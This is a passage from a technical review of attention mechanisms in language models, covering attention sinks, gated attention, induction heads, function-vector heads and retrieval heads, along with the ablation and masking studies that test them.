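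Suppose a word's vector has 4,096 entries. Two of them are 2,000 and 1,000, and the rest are about 0.2 in size. The two large entries give the vector a length of about 2,236. The others, which hold everything specific to the word, have a combined length of about 13, or 0.6 percent of the total. After normalization, the keys and values computed from this vector are almost the same whatever the word is.

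The authors argue that massive activations and sinks have different functions. Massive activations act across the whole model as constants that work like extra parameters, while sinks regulate the output of individual heads. The authors call the overlap "largely an architectural artifact", because current transformers normalize the input to each layer but not the residual stream, where an enormous value can therefore persist. When they retrained models with a different normalization, the activations shrank but the sinks remained. They could suppress either one without making the model worse at predicting text. A massive activation at a token therefore suggests that heads receive a constant from it, but the absence of one doesn't show that the token supplies content.

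Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *BOS Summary*, tried to make the first token carry information about the prompt. While the model read the prompt, they lifted the causal mask for that token in one layer so it could attend to the entire prompt. Every other token kept the normal mask, and the model then generated its answer as usual. The first token's vector had been nearly the same for every input, but after the change the team could use it to pick out the right input from 500 candidates up to 68 percent of the time in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 97 percent in Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 0.2 percent by chance.

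The change also raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average accuracy across four reading and reasoning tests from 56.2 percent with ordinary step-by-step prompting to 60.9 percent, and Gemma-3-12B's from 68.0 to 70.8 percent. The gains varied by task, and the team chose the layer separately for each model and test, using a tenth of the data. So later tokens can get useful information through the first position when the model has put some there. After the change, attention to the first token fell by 52 percentage points in Qwen3-VL and by 2 in Llama, so part of the original stripe evidently depended on that token being constant.

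### Catch, tag, release

Sinks that form later in a text are not subject to the same restriction, because a token in the middle has already attended to what came before it. Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, accept that the first token may be an off position, but argue that later sinks label groups of tokens. Their "catch, tag, release" account has three steps:

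1. A sink catches the attention of a run of tokens that follow it.
2. The head adds the sink's value vector to each of them, which gives them all the same tag.
3. The tagged tokens continue through the residual stream, where later layers can use the tag to select them as a group.

The paper demonstrates the mechanism with a two-layer model that averages the numbers after a separator. Each token has two coordinates, one for its number and one for its tag. A number starts with a tag of −1 and the separator with a large negative tag, here −10. The attention score in the first layer is the dot product of two tokens' vectors. For a later number and the separator it is (−1) × (−10) = 10, while two small numbers score only a little above 1, so almost all the attention of the later numbers goes to the separator. The value matrix reverses the sign of the tag and discards the number. For the sequence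 0.4, 0.7, separator, 0.2, 0.6, this gives approximately:

| Token | Tag at the start | Added by the first layer | Tag afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.7 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Separator | −10 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −1 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.6 | −1 | 10 | 9 |

In the second layer, the last token attends according to the tags. The two tagged numbers have equal, very high scores, so each gets half the attention, and the output is their average, 0.4. The theorem shows that the result becomes exact as the separator's tag grows. The paper's claim that averaging "necessitates" the mechanism is stronger than the theorem, which only gives one set of weights that works. Other solutions may exist.

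The separator in this example sends the same vector every time. The later layer uses the tag to detect that a token comes after the separator. The model needs this positional information to get the answer right, but it isn't about the content of the sink token.

The evidence from a trained model is mostly visual. Zhang's team found two sinks in a prompt in one early head of the 14-billion-parameter model Phi-3 Medium. The head's outputs separated into two groups according to which sink each token attended to, and a similar grouping was still visible in layer 17. The team also compared ways of compressing the model by half. Worked examples in the prompt helped more after compression with a method that preserves sinks than with two methods that lose some of them, and with one of those two they didn't help at all. Since the methods differ in many other respects, this is weak evidence that the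 tags caused the difference.

*Attention Sinks*, the paper's final version, adds probing experiments, which test whether a property can be read from a model's internal vectors. The tags contained information such as whether a statement was true, though probing does not show whether later layers use it. In reasoning models, the mechanism involved more heads and explained more of the variation among token vectors.

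If this account holds for reasoning traces, a stripe could appear at the period or line break that ends a sentence. That token might hold a summary of the sentence or only mark the start of a new part of the trace. In either case, blocking attention to it would disturb later predictions, even if the sentence's content had no effect on the answer.

*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* provides a little more evidence that some sinks carry content. It describes a hallucination classifier that received only scores computed from attention maps, yet relied mostly on sinks whose value vectors have large norms. This is consistent with those sinks broadcasting information, but a correlation with hallucination doesn't establish what the vectors contain.

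### Removing the heads that use the first token

If a head that attends mainly to the first token does nothing, removing it should be harmless. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, ranked the heads of four models by their average attention to the beginning-of-sequence token. They removed the highest-ranked heads by zeroing each head's part of the output matrix. They left the first and last layers intact and did not adjust the models afterward to compensate.

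Removing any single high-ranked head hardly changed accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, but removing a low-ranked head sometimes lowered accuracy. The high-ranked heads were concentrated in the deeper layers. The table shows the effect of removing many heads at once. Average accuracy is calculated over eight multiple-choice tests, including MMLU. Lower perplexity is better.

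| Model | Pruning ratio | Average accuracy | MMLU accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 64.8% → 64.1% | 59.7% → 59.4% | 10.2 → 11.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 64.9% → 64.3% | 70.1% → 69.0% | 17.3 → 19.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 71.6% → 69.4% | 74.1% → 71.1% | 10.2 → 13.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 67.3% → 63.1% | 65.3% → 52.4% | 7.7 → 20.6 |

At the lower ratio, the models lost less than one percentage point of average accuracy. Attention to the first token was also a better guide to which parts could be removed than the size of the weights or activations. At a ratio of 25 percent, a standard method based on weights and activations left Llama with an average accuracy of 57.2 percent, although its perplexity was only 10.8.

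Pruning these heads nearly tripled Llama's perplexity and lowered its score by 13 points on MMLU, the test the team had used to rank the heads, so they are not all idle. Other heads may compensate for one missing head but not for a quarter of them. A head with high average attention to the first token can also be active at a minority of positions, like the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B, and multiple-choice tests may rarely involve those positions. The pruning results therefore support the view that these heads mostly do nothing on such tests, but they don't justify ignoring a head because its average is high.

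### Models that let a head output nothing

Model designers can give a head another way to add nothing, so that it no longer needs a sink in the text. One method adds a learned number to the denominator of the softmax. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models do this:

$$A_{t,j} = \frac{e^{\mathrm{score}_{t,j}}}{\sum_{r \le t} e^{\mathrm{score}_{t,r}} + e^{b}}$$

Each head learns its own b. The extra term takes a share of the attention but has no value vector, so the weights on the real tokens can sum to less than 1. If no token matches the query well, nearly all the attention goes to the extra term.

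The other method, gated attention, leaves the softmax unchanged and scales the head's output afterwards:

$$o'_t = \sigma(x_t W_g) \cdot o_t$$

Here x is the normalized vector at the current position, W is a learned matrix, and σ is the sigmoid function, which outputs a number between 0 and 1. A gate near 0 switches the head off at that position, whatever it attends to. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared more than 30 variants on models of 1.7 and 15 billion parameters. The best variant used a separate gate value for each dimension of each head's output. It reduced the average share of attention on the first token from 46.7 to 4.8 percent, and in one layer from 83 to 4 percent. Gating also lowered the 15-billion-parameter model's perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76 in a comparison on 400 billion training tokens.

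Fu's team shows that an ordinary sink already works as a gate. If the sink's value vector is zero, the head's output is

$$o_t = (1 - A_{t,\mathrm{sink}}) \sum_{j \ne \mathrm{sink}} \tilde{A}_{t,j}\, v_j$$

where Ã are the attention weights on the other tokens, rescaled to sum to 1. The weight on the sink therefore determines how much the head adds, while the other weights determine what it adds. A bright stripe at such a sink is information about the head, which is mostly off, and not about the token.

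As a trace grows, the same score lead over other tokens gives the sink a smaller share of the attention, so this built-in gate closes less tightly unless the head widens that lead. Sok's team found that heads with strong first-token sinks keep their focus on that token as the text grows.

Heads still switch off in the newer designs, but the attention map no longer shows it. On documents of 2,000 tokens, Fu's team found no stripe of heavy attention to the first token in GPT-OSS or in Qwen3-Next, a gated model from Alibaba. But many heads in both models contributed little on average, as in Llama-3.1-8B.

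Such designs do not always remove sinks. As noted earlier, a learned sink in MiniMax's experiments replaced the first token in only some heads. Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, could not reproduce the effect of gating in models of about a million parameters. Changing the training objective, with the architecture fixed, removed almost all of the sink. They acknowledge that models that small may behave differently. They also point to a variant from Qiu's team in which all heads shared one gate. It left 30.1 percent of attention on the first token, presumably because a shared gate cannot switch off one head while the others remain active.

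Gating can also increase broadcasting. Fesser's team trained image models with and without gating. The gate reduced do-nothing sinks from 0.25 per image to zero, but broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. Adding a pathway that shared information across the whole image without passing through any token reduced broadcast sinks to 0.53.

### A test for reasoning traces

Models with gates or learned sinks offer a way to test whether stripes in reasoning traces are artifacts. In an ordinary model, a receiver head that concentrates on one sentence may be using that sentence's content, or it may be placing unneeded attention on one of its tokens. A head with a working gate can switch off without placing attention this way. If the stripes at particular sentences disappeared in a gated model, most of them were probably places where heads put unneeded attention. If they remained, the need to switch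 off could not be their main cause.

The fairest comparison would use two models with the same data and training, one with gates and one without. Qiu's team trained such pairs for ordinary text prediction, and the same approach would work for models that then learn to reason. Comparing GPT-OSS with Llama would be much harder to interpret, since they differ in almost everything else. Counting stripes would not be enough, because gating might remove do-nothing sinks and add broadcast ones, as it did for images. The experimenter would also have to measure the value vectors and swap them between traces to rule out constants. Stripes that come from the geometry of queries and keys could also remain after gating.

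The published measurements on gated models do not show whether a heavily attended sentence in a reasoning trace carries information. Qiu's figure of 4.8 percent comes from held-out test texts, and Fu's attention maps come from a collection of long documents. Both also concern the first token, whereas the stripes in question are at sentences in the middle. The question matters more in practice as large models adopt gates. Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, has them in the 24 of its 93 layers that still attend over the whole text, according to Rizwan and colleagues. Its developers reported benchmark scores but no measurements of its attention sinks.

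## Induction heads: copying what followed last time

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to the token that followed it, and makes the model more likely to predict that token again. If "Mrs Dursley" appears early in a text, an induction head at a later "Mrs" attends to "Dursley" and raises its probability. The attended token supplies real content, which the first token in most models does not. But the head finds this token by matching words, and two passages can share words without one depending on the other.

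*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines these heads by two properties. Prefix matching means the head attends to the token that would come next if an earlier pattern repeated. Copying means the head's output raises the attended token's logit, the score from which the model computes that token's probability. The test text is a sequence of random tokens that appears twice. The tokens follow no pattern the model could have learned in training, so it can predict the second appearance only by using the first.

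### The circuit on A B C A B

Suppose the text so far is A B C A B. The pattern suggests C as the next token. To find C, a head at the second B has to search for a token that follows a B, but C's vector at first contains no information about the token before it. A head in an earlier layer has to add that information.

1. At C, a previous-token head attends one position back and writes "I follow B" into the residual stream.
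2. In a later layer, the induction head computes its key for C from the updated residual stream, so the key now encodes "follows B".
3. At the second B, the induction head's query encodes "looking for a token that follows B". It matches the key at C, and most of the attention goes there.
4. The value and output matrices copy the identity of C into the residual stream at the second B, which raises the logit of C.

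The identity of C hardly affects step 3, as Olsson and colleagues point out. The match depends on the token before it.

The circuit needs two layers, and one-layer models never developed induction heads. Researchers tested this explanation by changing the architecture so that each key could be a learned mixture of the current token's key and the previous token's. One-layer models with this change learned to make much better use of earlier text. GPT-2 has a second mechanism that produces the same result, in which an earlier head copies the position of the current token's previous occurrence and the induction head shifts it forward by one.

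Some induction heads also match tokens that are similar but not identical. One such head, in a model with 13 billion parameters, followed a sentence through its English, French and German versions, attending to the word whose meaning came next.

### The induction score

*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the usual measure of prefix matching. For N random tokens followed by the same N tokens, the score is

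$$\text{induction score} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1} A_{N+k,\;k+1}$$

Position N + k holds the second copy of the token at position k, and position k + 1 holds the token that followed the first copy. A head scores 1 if, from position N + k, it always puts all its attention on position k + 1. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that the best head in each of eight small open models scored between 0.87 and 0.98, while a random head would be expected to score about 0.011. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts any head scoring above 0.3 as an induction head and finds 13 to 15 of them in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters.

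The score measures only attention, so it can't distinguish a head that copies the attended token from one that suppresses it. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes "anti-induction" heads, which find the repeated prefix and then lower the probability of the token that followed it. The strongest one in the smallest GPT-2 is head 7 of layer 10.

The score can also miss heads that contribute. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) grouped heads by their weights and found one group responsible for almost all of a model's ability to predict repeated random text. The five heads in that group that behaved like induction heads accounted for only 60.8 percent of the ability. The group's other heads did almost nothing individually but provided backup.

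### The 2022 evidence

Language models predict later tokens better than early ones because they have more text to draw on. Olsson's team called this in-context learning and measured it as the drop in prediction loss between the 50th and the 500th token. Across 34 models, they found that this drop grew suddenly, from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. At 0.4 nats, a model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th. Induction heads appeared in the same short period of training.

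In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the model was better after the transition at completing "The Dursleys", which had appeared earlier. It was worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

The strongest evidence came from ablating induction heads in small models without MLPs, which removed almost all in-context learning. The team had no ablations for their largest models, and in their abstract they describe the evidence for "larger models with MLPs" as "correlational." They also suggested a possible confound. A model may learn at that point in training to combine the outputs of different layers, which would make induction heads and many other mechanisms possible.

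### Function-vector heads

In-context learning more often means learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared two candidate mechanisms for it, induction heads and function-vector heads, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A function-vector head's output encodes the task itself, such as "give the capital of this country".

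To find function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over intact prompts for a task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed what the task was, and replaced the head's output with that average:

$$S_{FV} = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

Here p̃ is the shuffled prompt, a is the head's output, ā is its average, and f(…)[y] is the model's output for the correct answer y. A high score means that the head's average output is enough to restore some of the model's ability to do the task.

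In seven models, no head was in the top 2 percent for both induction and function-vector scores. In the other five, the two top sets overlapped by 5 to 15 percent. But the scores were correlated. In most models, the top function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked about as high on function-vector score.

This correlation affects the results of ablation experiments. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the heads with the highest induction scores, accuracy on 19 tasks fell by more than when they removed random heads. They then repeated the experiment but kept any head whose function-vector score was in the top 2 percent. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads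 still lowered accuracy a lot, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size. An earlier study, *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), had reported large effects from ablating induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt attribute such results largely to heads that are both induction heads and function-vector heads.

Olsson's measure gave the opposite order in models above 345 million parameters, where removing induction heads reduced the improvement between the 50th and 500th token more than removing function-vector heads did. The two papers therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same split in three more models. It also found that the damage from removing induction heads kept growing later in the text, while the damage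 from removing function-vector heads leveled off. Induction heads may therefore matter more for next-token prediction in a long reasoning trace than short prompts suggest.

Heads selected by their attention pattern may also share another property, and ablating the heads removes both. Before attributing an ablation's effect to the pattern, the experimenter has to separate the two, as Yin and Steinhardt did.

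### How induction heads form in training

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, worked out how a simplified two-layer transformer without MLPs learns. The model received a list of labeled items, then one of the items again, and had to produce its label. The team proved that if all weights start at zero and the data have no preferred direction, training changes only 19 independent quantities, however large the model is.

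Only three of the 19 grew large in experiments, and they correspond to the steps of the circuit. One makes each label attend to the item before it, another makes the repeated item attend to the matching label, and the third outputs that label. When the team let the model learn only these three, the induction head formed in almost the same way, and slightly faster. The team also proved that the three always emerge in a fixed order and that the training time this takes grows with the square of the context length. Real models start from random weights and have MLPs, so the proof is at most a guide to them.

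Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) changed the training of more realistic models in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained two models with a billion parameters each, one in the usual way and the other without training signal from tokens it could have predicted by repeating an earlier pair of tokens. This removed 31.7 percent of the signal. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model completed repeated random sequences with 93.7 percent accuracy, and the altered one with 13.3 percent. Removing the same amount of signal at random positions had almost no effect.

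The altered model could still learn tasks from examples. On 34 tasks that call for new answers, such as naming a capital, it averaged 19.5 percent, compared with 20.6 percent for the ordinary model. When none of the examples had the same answer as the question, it scored higher than the ordinary model, at 22.1 percent compared with 15.1. So, at least at this size, a model can learn tasks from examples without induction heads appearing suddenly. Şahin and colleagues report that the altered model still had heads with the induction attention pattern, but six of the ten with the highest scores lowered the probability of the correct token, compared with two in the ordinary model.

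Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, mixed short copying exercises into the training text of models with up to a billion parameters. The exercises made induction heads more active but did not reliably improve learning from examples. Removing the top 2 percent of induction heads in each layer caused the largest relative drop in the models trained only on natural text, so the more active heads were not more important to their models.

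Induction heads matter for copying. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) silenced the 16 heads with the highest induction scores in Pythia, an open model family. Accuracy at reproducing combinations shown in the prompt fell from 66 to 26 percent in one test and from 81 to 56 percent in another.

### Word overlap in a reasoning trace

Reasoning traces contain a lot for induction heads to match, because models restate the problem and their earlier results. *Copy Less, Ground More* (Fang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much seven models copied from the prompt when solving arithmetic problems hidden in long irrelevant text. With prompts of 8,000 tokens, the share of three-token sequences in the trace that also occurred in the prompt ranged from 20.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 43.7 percent for Qwen3.5-9B. With 64,000 tokens, more than half of the ten-token sequences in the Qwen model's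 traces also occurred in the prompt.

Much of the copied text was irrelevant. In DeepSeek-V3.2 traces that reached the right answer, more of the copied text came from passages needed for the solution and less from filler. The problems were built to contain filler, so traces on other problems probably copy less. The team did not measure attention, but every copied passage gives an induction head a match, whether or not the solution uses it.

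Suppose a trace contains these three sentences, far apart:

- Sentence 5: "Blue and green make 34 between them."
- Sentence 12: "If the red box holds 7 coins, the total is 41."
- Sentence 40: "If the red box holds 9 coins, the total is 43."

Sentence 40 depends on sentence 5, since 34 plus 9 is 43. It does not depend on sentence 12, which works out a different case. An idealized induction head behaves as follows while the model writes sentence 40:

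| Current token | Attends to, in sentence 12 | Makes more likely | Correct next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | box | box | box |
| holds | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| 9 | no match | nothing | coins |
| coins | the comma | a comma | a comma |
| is | 41 | 41 | 43 |

The head attends to sentence 12 at almost every word of sentence 40. At the two places where the sentences differ in substance, it promotes the wrong number. Sentence 5 supplies the number the calculation needs, but it shares no words with sentence 40, and the head doesn't attend to it. If we averaged the head's attention weights by sentence, sentence 12 would look like the source of sentence 40.

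Repetition can also draw more attention to an early sentence simply because it came first. Suppose a trace states a formula once and restates it ten times, and an induction head divides its attention evenly among all earlier copies. The original receives one unit of attention from the first restatement, half a unit from the second, a third from the third, and so on, for a total of about 2.9 units. The fifth restatement receives only about 0.65.

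We could check for this by rewording sentence 12 without changing its meaning. An induction head that matches exact words should then attend to it less, while a head that responds to its content should not. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) similarly replaced the first A in short "A B … A" sequences with another token. The induction heads kept between −1 and 4 percent of their direct contribution to B, so nearly all of it had depended on the repeated token. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) found that induction heads in Llama-2-7B responded most strongly to the order of repeated items when the two sentences had the same surface form. Resampling sentence 12 would then show whether its content affects the final answer.

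A link between two steps can be real even when they share words, however, because a step that uses an earlier result often repeats it. Sometimes matching the repeated word is itself the inference. *Deductive Logic in Language Models* (2025) trained a small model to decide whether one letter implies another, given rules such as "A implies B" and "B implies E". The model used induction heads to chain the rules, which requires finding the earlier B. Researchers therefore have to control for word overlap as a confound. A replication of the receiver-head findings on legal reasoning also raised this concern.

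### Repetition loops

Reasoning models sometimes repeat the same sentences until they reach their length limit, and induction heads are an obvious possible cause. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 700 problems designed to provoke loops. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the model whose traces Bogdan's team analyzed, got stuck repeating statements in 37 percent of cases, while Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a chat model of the same size, never did. Both got stuck repeating digits in just under a fifth of cases, so only the statement loops were specific to the reasoning model.

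Once a loop began, the repeated text drew a growing share of attention, as we would expect if induction heads were involved. But the model usually repeated ideas before it repeated any wording, so exact word matching is unlikely to start these loops, though it could sustain them.

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) traces the start of loops to imperfect learning. Suppose that in the training data the right next step has a probability of 0.7 and going back to an earlier step has 0.3. If a model can't tell the right step from four wrong ones, it divides the 0.7 among the five and gives each 0.14. Going back is then the most probable choice, so a model that always takes the most probable option will go back again and again. In line with this, when the models always took the most probable option on competition problems, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped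 in 30 percent of its answers, while QwQ-32B, the larger model that had generated its training data, looped in 4 percent.

The team also saw models become more confident in the repeated text with each round. Induction heads could produce this effect, since each round adds another earlier passage with the same continuation. Neither team tested this by switching the heads off. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, blamed induction heads for repetition in language models generally, but Wang withdrew the paper in December 2025. A direct test would ablate the induction heads just after a trace starts to loop, sparing those that are also function-vector heads. It would then compare how often the model escapes the loop with how often it escapes after ablation of random heads in the same layers.

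## Retrieval heads: copying from far back in a long text

A retrieval head is an attention head that attends to a relevant passage far back in a long text while the model copies from it. If a document gives a password once and the prompt ends with a request for it, retrieval heads attend to the password as the model writes it out. An induction head finds its token by matching repeated words, but a retrieval head can find its token in any way, as long as the token is in the relevant passage and the model then writes it. The induction score does not depend on what the model writes.

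### The needle test and the retrieval score

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. They used the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which an experimenter hides a sentence (the needle) in a long unrelated text (the haystack) and asks a question that only the needle answers. One needle was that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to "eat a sandwich in ...". The team checked by hand that the model could not answer from its training, so a correct answer had to come from the needle.

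While the model writes its answer, a head copies a token if two conditions hold. The token with the head's highest attention weight must lie in the needle, and it must be the same as the token the model is writing. With k for the tokens of the needle and g for the tokens that head h copies, the score is

$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

Suppose the needle is just the six words "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park", each a single token, and the model repeats them correctly. One head might behave as follows:

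| Token the model writes | Token with the head's highest weight | Copied? |
|---|---|---|
| eat | "eat" in the needle | yes |
| a | "a" in another sentence | no |
| sandwich | "sandwich" in the needle | yes |
| in | "Dolores" in the needle | no |
| Dolores | "Dolores" in the needle | yes |
| Park | the first token of the text | no |

The head copies three tokens out of six, so it scores 0.5 on this test. Wu's team averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, using three needles, 20 text lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens, and 10 positions in each text. They counted a head as a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1.

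The score credits a head for a word only if that word gets the head's highest attention weight. A head that puts 50 percent of its attention on the first token of the text and 45 percent on the correct word gets no credit for that word, while a head that puts 10 percent on the correct word and less on every other token gets full credit. The score can therefore miss heads with a strong attention sink. Like the induction score, it also credits anti-induction heads whenever the model writes the token they suppress.

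### Overlap with induction heads

An induction head could produce much of a word-for-word answer. Once the model has written "Dolores", the only earlier "Dolores" is in the needle, so an induction head attends to the word that followed it, "Park". If the model then writes "Park", the head's retrieval score increases. The first word of the answer, "eat", is a better test because the model has not yet repeated anything from the needle (unless it first restates the question). A head that attends to "eat" at that point must find it without matching a repeated word.

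Wu and colleagues consider retrieval heads distinct from induction heads. They point out that the work on induction heads concerned smaller models and learning from examples, while theirs concerned larger models that answer questions. But these are differences between the studies, and the same head could appear in both. Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, distinguishes retrieval heads by their task, which is to fetch a distant passage needed to answer a question, and adds that the two groups need not coincide. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, by contrast, likens the needle test to what induction heads do. The two groups make up similar shares of heads, though this doesn't show that they are the same heads. About 3 percent of heads in Llama-3-8B have an induction score of at least 0.3, and Bayram classed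 4.6 percent of heads in Llama-3.1-8B as retrieval heads.

Paraphrasing is a better test of whether retrieval heads only continue repeated phrases, because matching exact words helps less when the model has to use new ones. The conference version of the original paper, by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), includes a few examples. In one, a model read about an invented desert with glowing sands and then answered a question about it. The model told a story about gnomes when 100 retrieval heads were masked, but kept to the text when 100 random heads were masked instead. This suggests that at least some retrieval heads do more than continue a repeated phrase.

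### Five claims about retrieval heads

Wu's team studied models from four families (Llama, Yi, Qwen and Mistral), most with 6 to 34 billion parameters. They concluded that retrieval heads are universal, sparse, intrinsic, dynamically activated and causal.

Retrieval heads are called "universal" because every tested model that can handle long texts has them. This is partly expected, since a model cannot repeat a needle unless some of its heads attend to it. In a later study, Bayram also found retrieval heads in all four models tested.

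Retrieval heads are rare. Only 3 to 6 percent of a model's heads score above 0.1, and only 0.1 to 0.8 percent score above 0.5, while 45 to 73 percent score exactly zero. The share depends on how designers divide a model into heads. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) compared models of the same size and found that those with fewer, wider heads had about as many retrieval heads as the others, and so a larger share. Counts can also vary within one model family. Bayram found 87 retrieval heads among the 1,024 in the finished OLMo-2-7B, but between 300 and 449 in checkpoints from the later part of its main training run. The reason is unclear.

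"Intrinsic" means that the heads already exist in the base model and remain after later training. The retrieval scores of base models and their descendants correlated at 0.84 to 0.91, even when the descendant had learned to read texts of 80,000 tokens instead of 4,000. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-8B with a version that had also learned to process images, and found that 46 of the 58 strongest text-retrieval heads were the same. The original study also reports correlations near zero between model families, but these are not very informative because heads are numbered arbitrarily, and head 5 in one family has no reason to correspond to head 5 in another.

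Retrieval heads are dynamically activated, meaning that most of them copy only some of the time. In a long-context version of Llama-2-7B, 12 heads copied at least one token of the needle in every test. Weaker heads copied only certain phrases, such as the sandwich or the park.

### What happens without them

The evidence that retrieval heads are causal comes from masking them. When Wu's team masked the top 20 in the same Llama model, it scored 63.6 on the needle test, compared with 94.7 when they masked 20 random heads. With 50 masked, about 5 percent of the total, all the models they tested scored below 50. They used different needles for these tests than for choosing the heads.

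With the strongest retrieval heads masked, a model would first leave out part of the needle, such as the sandwich. With more heads masked, it made up an answer, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. When models made up answers, the retrieval heads were attending mostly to the first token of the text, as we would expect if heads attend to this attention sink when they are inactive.

Later studies found larger effects. Bayram's needle contained a code of five random characters. The third row of the table comes from Li, Wang and colleagues, who used an image as the needle.

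| Model | Heads masked | Accuracy before masking | Retrieval heads masked | Random heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 87 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58 | 100% | 58% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58 | 55% | 0% | 35.7% |

Random heads from across the model are a weak comparison, because retrieval heads are not spread evenly over the layers and some layers matter more than others. Li's team also masked 58 other heads, chosen at random from the same layers as the retrieval heads. Accuracy fell to 22.8 percent, so masking these heads reproduced more than half of the 55-point loss caused by masking the retrieval heads. The remaining 23 points are better evidence that the retrieval heads in particular matter.

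Bayram also tested which query and key dimensions these heads need to copy from far back in the text. Rotary position embeddings rotate dimensions at different speeds, and only the slowest still distinguish positions thousands of tokens apart. Zeroing the 32 slowest of 128 dimensions in OLMo-2's 30 strongest retrieval heads reduced accuracy from 100 to 17.5 percent, while zeroing 32 random dimensions reduced it only to 98 percent.

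On questions about recent news articles, masking retrieval heads lowered Mistral-7B-Instruct's score by 9.2 and 23.1 percent in Wu's two conditions, while masking random heads made no significant difference. On tests of mathematics, multi-step questions and general knowledge, masking retrieval heads significantly hurt the model's performance when it reasoned step by step but had little effect when it answered directly. In one problem, which asked how far James runs in a week if he runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, the masked model lost track of the numbers and answered 360 meters instead of 540.

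Part of this contrast comes from a floor effect. When the model answered directly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored between 1.8 and 2.8 percent in every condition. These scores had little room to fall, so the result can't show that the model can answer directly without retrieval heads. Scores on the general-knowledge test stayed around 55 percent, which avoids the floor effect, but its questions require little information from the prompt.

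Li's team found a smaller contrast on four tests of reasoning about images. Masking the heads lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's average score by 38.8 points with step-by-step reasoning and by 24.3 points without it. A model that reasons in steps has to look back more often, but it also writes more tokens while the heads are masked, so it has more chances to make a mistake.

### Dropping the exact-copy requirement

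The original score misses any head that finds a relevant passage without copying its words. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) proposed a broader score in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*. They measured how much attention the words of a question give to the passages that hold the answer:

$$\text{QRscore}_h(q) = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{d \in D^*} \sum_{i \in q} \sum_{j \in d} A^{h}_{i,j}$$

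Here q is the question, D* is the set of passages marked as relevant, and A is the attention weight from token i to token j. If an average of 30 percent of the question tokens' attention in a head goes to those passages, the head's score is 0.3, and computing it doesn't require the model to generate any text.

Zhang's team used 70 questions about long chat histories to rank the heads of Llama-3.1-8B. When they masked the top 32, the model failed the needle test almost completely. Masking the top 32 heads by the original score did much less damage, even though that score comes from the needle test. The two groups of 32 shared only 8 heads.

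The overlap may be small because the two scores measure attention at different times, rather than because copying and finding are separate abilities. The original score measures attention while the model writes the answer, and the new one measures it while the model reads the question. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, varied such choices one at a time in a model that processes images. When they changed only the positions at which they measured attention, a median of 49 of the top 100 heads stayed the same, compared with 96 to 99 for two random halves of the same data. Bayram found a similar sensitivity with two ways of detecting copying. Of the heads that either method selected in Qwen2.5-7B, only 22 percent were selected by both.

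Some of the retrieval evidently happens before the model starts to answer. Li's team found that masking retrieval heads only while the model wrote its answer did much less damage than masking them throughout. This may explain why the heads that respond to the question matter so much.

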